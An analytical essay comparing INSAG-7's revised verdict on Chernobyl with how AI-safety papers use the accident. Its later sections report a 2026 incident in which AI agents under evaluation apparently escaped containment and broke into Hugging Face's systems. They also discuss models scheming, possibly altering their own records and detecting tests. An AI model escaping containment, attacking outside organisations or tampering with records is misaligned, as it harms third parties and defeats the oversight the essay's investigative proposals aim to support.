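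INSAG said that its first report, INSAG-1, stood except where the new report clearly changed it. According to the IAEA's catalogue, INSAG still "stands by the general conclusions" of 1986. However, it gave much less weight to the Soviet view that the operators were almost entirely to blame, and it withdrew several specific charges. It continued to regard human error as a major cause.

INSAG still directed its strongest criticism at the operators. It called the long failure to correct the rod fault "reprehensible", but wrote "most reprehensibly" of the staff's unapproved changes to the test. When they could not reach 700 MW, they changed the test conditions on the spot instead of stopping to think, although they knew that the plant was far from its intended state. Some people had told INSAG that this was acceptable because no general rule forbade running at 200 MW. INSAG rejected the argument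 because the staff had improvised a test in a reactor that their own earlier actions had made highly unstable.

That is a sound criticism of their conduct, and it does not depend on any rule the Soviet experts had invented. It is less convincing as a reason to rank the operators' fault above the designers'. The institutes had known about the rod fault for more than two years, while the staff decided within about an hour and, if the Commission is right, did not know about it.

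Short summaries of the accident often omit part of this verdict. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, opens its page *Chernobyl Accident 1986* by blaming a flawed design and inadequately trained personnel, without mentioning the regulator or the earlier warnings. The emphasis on training also needs a caveat, because the Commission cited psychological studies that found Chernobyl's staff no better and no worse than those at other Soviet nuclear plants, with qualifications that were satisfactory by Soviet standards. But they did not know this reactor's particular dangers, because its designers had not told them.

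### Safety culture as an explanation

INSAG also concluded that the accident had "flowed from deficient safety culture" at the plant and throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors. INSAG had coined the term in 1986. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991) defines it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which gives nuclear safety overriding priority and the attention its importance warrants. Its two parts are the framework that managers create and the attitudes of the staff who work within it.

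The definition is vague. INSAG partly acknowledged this in INSAG-4, writing that there was no consensus on the term's meaning and that the qualities involved were "generally intangible". It proposed judging them by visible signs, such as clear responsibilities, adequate resources and independent review. It expected every organisation to reply that it already did these things, so it provided detailed questions for self-examination.

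A more serious problem is circular reasoning. Investigators who infer a poor safety culture from an accident cannot then use that culture to explain the accident, and parts of INSAG-7 are open to this criticism. INSAG assumed, for example, that practices at Chernobyl were typical of Soviet plants, and did not compare the accident records of plants with good and bad safety cultures. If Chernobyl was typical, a poor safety culture may explain why such an accident could happen in the Soviet Union, but not why it happened at this plant.

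Some of INSAG's evidence avoids the problem because it does not depend on the accident having happened. The staff left the emergency cooling disconnected for a long time, which had no effect on the outcome but still shows a casual attitude to a safety system. The breaches of design regulations and the unanswered letters of 1983 and 1984 are also signs of poor safety practice.

The term "safety culture" can also spread blame so widely that nobody is held responsible. INSAG-7 limits this danger by listing specific failings, including a design below the standards of its time, inadequate safety analysis, poor exchange of information, operators' weak respect for procedures and a regulator unable to resist pressure for production. Investigators can check each of these and connect it with an organisation. The last item on the list, "a general lack of safety culture", adds little to the others. It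 mainly serves to suggest that they had a common origin, which INSAG asserted but did not prove.

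## How writers on AI use Chernobyl, and how a 2026 AI incident was explained

Writers on AI draw several lessons from Chernobyl, and few of them cite INSAG-7. Those who know only the 1986 account will compare AI accidents to one caused by reckless operators. Reading INSAG-7, the 1992 account, would lead them to think of a dangerous design and of institutions that failed to act on warnings.

### What AI texts take from Chernobyl

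In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside classify Chernobyl as an organisational accident, alongside the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They list INSAG-7 among their references. They divide the catastrophic risks of AI into malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and "rogue AIs" that people can no longer control. To prevent organisational failures, they recommend a strong safety culture, audits and several layers of defence.

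INSAG-7 only partly supports this classification, because INSAG considered the reactor's physical characteristics the most important cause. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the internal properties of AI systems mainly under rogue AIs, which they regard as a more technical problem. The rod fault belongs under both headings, because it was a property of the reactor and it remained after the responsible institutes had measured it. A developer that treated Chernobyl only as a lesson about organisations might improve its procedures but leave a dangerous system unchanged.

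The 1986 verdict also still appears in recent work as a finding of the IAEA. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with access to confidential information should check AI developers' safety claims. In a passage on other industries, they write that the IAEA blamed Chernobyl on flaws in the reactor design but also on "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules".

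That phrase comes from INSAG-1, the IAEA report of September 1986, which introduces it with the words "As described by the Soviet experts". INSAG-1 said that the errors caused the accident in combination with reactor features that amplified their effects. Brundage and colleagues mention the design first, which matches the priorities of INSAG-7 in 1992, but they also repeat INSAG-1's accusation from 1986. They took the phrase from a February 2025 version of the World Nuclear Association's page on the accident. In the April 2026 version, the World Nuclear Association attributes the phrase to INSAG-1 and then explains how INSAG-7 shifted the emphasis. Brundage and colleagues don't mention that the phrase dates from 1986 or that INSAG later revised its account.

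The mistake barely weakens their argument that auditors should examine a company's practices as well as its technology. But a quotation about operators breaking rules mainly supports checking the operators. INSAG-7 would have supported the argument better, because it criticizes the designers and the regulator as well as the plant.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses Chernobyl as an example of three lessons that AI developers have not learned, about rushed work, systems that fail although each component works, and blame that falls on operators. (AUC is a common score for a model's performance.) For the third lesson, the paper borrows the researcher M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Its main example is a 2018 accident in which an Uber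 test car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

The term fits the events of 1986 and 1987 well. The Soviet delegation mainly blamed the staff, and a court then convicted only people from the plant. But Kroll and colleagues also write that investigators found no "operator deviation from procedure", citing a 2018 history by Plokhy rather than INSAG-7. INSAG-7 contradicts this claim. The staff broke the limit on the operating reactivity margin (ORM), among other rules.

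Their argument does not depend on this claim. A person can break a rule and still get more than a fair share of the blame, and Kroll and colleagues apply the term whether or not the operator could have helped prevent the failure.

Chernobyl is also a poor example of safe components forming an unsafe system. The rods moved as their designers intended, but a shutdown rod that can add reactivity is not a safe component. Engineers had measured this effect in 1983, so it was known before the accident. INSAG-7 fits another claim by Kroll and colleagues much better, that people usually know about the hazards before a disaster and fail to act on them.

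Spreading the blame across a whole system can leave no one accountable. Valery Legasov, who had presented the Soviet case in Vienna, later wrote that it was "impossible to find a single culprit", according to the World Nuclear Association. Kroll and colleagues warn of a similar outcome in AI, where so many people contribute to a system that none of them answers for it.

Developers usually train a language model on enormous amounts of text and adjust its behaviour to human values afterwards. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) compare this adjustment to an external safety device on an inherently unsafe reactor, and say engineers learned from Chernobyl that such a device is not enough. They want developers to build values into the training text from the start, for example by rewriting it as the experiences of a single narrator.

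They cite no source on Chernobyl, but their emphasis on inherent weaknesses agrees with INSAG-7's ranking of the causes. The details fit less well. The RBMK's emergency shutdown was an inadequate restraint on a dangerous core, but it could also add reactivity itself. Engineers also made the surviving RBMKs much safer without replacing them. Besides changing the rods and adding absorbers, they made the automatic shutdown faster and raised the fuel's enrichment from 1.8 to 2.4 per cent, according to the World Nuclear Association. A repetition of the accident was virtually impossible, according to a 1996 German safety report that the association cites.

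Some of these changes altered the behaviour of the core itself, which supports Aydin and colleagues' view that external devices are not enough. But the changes also show that engineers can correct an inherent weakness years after construction. The history of reactors cannot establish whether developers can do the same with a trained model.

People who consult INSAG-7 can still read it selectively. *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical guard who hears the control-room staff arguing and could stop the test by removing Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge. A commenter objected that a television series had invented the argument, recommended INSAG-7, and claimed that the accident would probably have happened within weeks or months even without Dyatlov. Someone who declined to read all 148 pages replied by quoting INSAG's criticism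 of the improvised test, and concluded that everyone in the room had been negligent.

The quotation was genuine, but it came from the part of INSAG-7 that criticises the operators. The commenter was right to doubt that one man's conduct explained the accident, but INSAG-7 does not establish that another accident was weeks away. The post's writer came closer to INSAG-7's findings by suggesting that AI researchers were "designing the RBMK reactor" rather than already in the control room on the night of the accident.

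### The Hugging Face incident

By 2026 AI developers were running powerful systems as well as designing them. Some of these were agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) relies on OpenAI's own report for the facts of the escape and the break-in.

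OpenAI was therefore explaining an accident with its own system, much as the institutes behind the RBMK had helped to explain theirs in 1986.

Besides covering what the agents did, a full explanation would have to establish who at OpenAI approved the arrangements for containing them, what checks those people relied on, and whether anyone had warned that the arrangements might fail. Evidence of this kind did much to change the verdict on Chernobyl.

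AI agents that can break out of their environment might also alter the records of what they did, so investigators would have to check that the records were intact. Chernobyl's investigators had poor instrument readings, but they did not face the risk that the system under investigation had tampered with them.

### Whether "the model misbehaved" is an adequate explanation

Barkett and colleagues write about how organisations gradually come to accept dangerous practices as normal, yet they mention the Hugging Face incident mainly as evidence that models scheme, which means covertly pursuing aims of their own. Explaining such an incident by saying that the model misbehaved is similar to the Soviet delegation's explanation in 1986 that the operators had erred. Barkett and colleagues do not make this comparison or use Chernobyl as one of their cases.

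The 1986 verdict blamed Chernobyl's operators, which helped to clear the reactor's designers, who worked for a different organisation. OpenAI both built the agents and ran the evaluation, so saying that the agents misbehaved is closer to saying that the reactor was unstable, and it cannot clear OpenAI in the same way.

An explanation of an accident can still protect the people who made particular decisions. A company could present a model's conduct as a surprising result of a new technology and say little about containment, monitoring or deadlines. The Soviet experts did something similar when they called the Chernobyl accident an extremely improbable combination of violations. Whether people could have foreseen either event depends on what they knew beforehand. Letters written before the Chernobyl accident supplied much of that evidence. For the Hugging Face incident, comparable evidence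 would have to come from before the attack, such as internal warnings or earlier tests in which agents tried to leave their environment.

Even a correct account of what the agents were trying to do would not fully explain the incident, because the people who designed their training helped shape the agents' behaviour.

People can still become moral crumple zones in accidents involving AI. Kroll and colleagues describe a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's recommendations and takes the blame for missing a dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues point out that a favourable audit could help a company in court by suggesting that someone else, such as a user, is to blame. This is fair if the company behaved responsibly, but it gives companies a reason to prefer lenient auditors.

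### Replaying an AI system's actions

Chernobyl investigators had to rely on calculations, which disagreed widely about the size of the power surge, because they could not rebuild Unit 4 and repeat the accident with different control rods. With an AI system, investigators can sometimes run the same scenario many times and change one condition.

An AI agent might attack a real organisation during an evaluation, perhaps because it did not understand that the target was real. Investigators could replay the scenario, tell the agent clearly that the target was real, and count how often it attacked. If the rate did not fall, ignorance would be a poor explanation. INSAG could not check what Chernobyl's operators had known in this way, and could say only that they probably did not know the ORM before the test.

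Replays also have statistical limits, because a model may act differently each time. Suppose that researchers run two versions of a scenario 50 times each, and that the true rate of attacks is 50 per cent in both. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

A real effect smaller than about 20 points could easily go unnoticed. These figures are only an illustration.

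A more important limit is that a replay tests only the conditions researchers choose to change. Telling the model more about its target tests whether what it knew explains its behaviour. Strengthening the containment would test how much the developer's arrangements contributed. If researchers vary only the model's instructions, they will learn about the model but very little about the organisation that ran it. No replay can show why managers approved a test or ignored a warning, so investigators still need documents and interviews.

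Models may also detect that they are being tested, so if a model attacks less often in a replay, the reason may be the changed condition, detection of the test, or both. An incident with many agents would be harder to replay than one with a single agent, because the agents can influence one another and small early differences could change what followed.

A replay also requires the right version of the model, its instructions and its tools, and the developer may control all of these. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that used confidential information. They proposed four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the two highest levels were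 not yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues also describe a "completeness problem", the difficulty of confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision process. INSAG faced the same difficulty in 1986, when the Soviet experts left out the rod fault.

Barkett and colleagues recommend a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the aviation regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full. This would make it harder for a company to publish only favourable evidence. The body would still need expertise, which they acknowledge accumulates mainly inside the companies that build the systems.

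By 1992, INSAG also had the advantage of being able to compare accounts from Soviet experts with opposing interests. When one company both builds the agents and runs the test, fewer insiders have a reason to contradict each other. An organisation that the agents harmed, such as Hugging Face, may supply some of the missing opposing accounts.

### Limits of the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to inform AI governance. Many concern weapons, arms races and international agreements, and domestic safety regulation is only one of the four areas Hatz identifies. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that outsiders find it hard to detect, that private companies develop much of it, and that it changes quickly and unpredictably. Experts also disagree about its risks.

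Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two things compared are not closely similar. It can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

This defence works well for INSAG-7's methods. Investigators of any accident can compare the accounts of witnesses with opposing interests, look for warnings written beforehand, and check whether a supposed rule existed. The defence works less well for claims about causes, such as the claim that adjusting a model after training will fail because a reactor's safety devices failed. The World Nuclear Association argues that the accident has little relevance to nuclear power outside the former Eastern Bloc because the RBMK's design was unique. As an industry body, it has an interest in saying so, but if engineers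 can learn little about other reactors from the RBMK's physics, they can learn even less about AI from it.

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that preventing one disastrous experiment is unlike making a whole field safe, and that AI has no global control room in which someone could intervene. The post's writer replied that the 2020 explosion in Beirut was a better comparison. Lebanese officials had passed responsibility for a warehouse of ammonium nitrate from one office to another for years. The objection works well against the popular story of Chernobyl, in which everything depends on a few people in one room, but is weaker against INSAG-7's account, in which Soviet institutes exchanged letters about a known fault and left it in place for more than two years.
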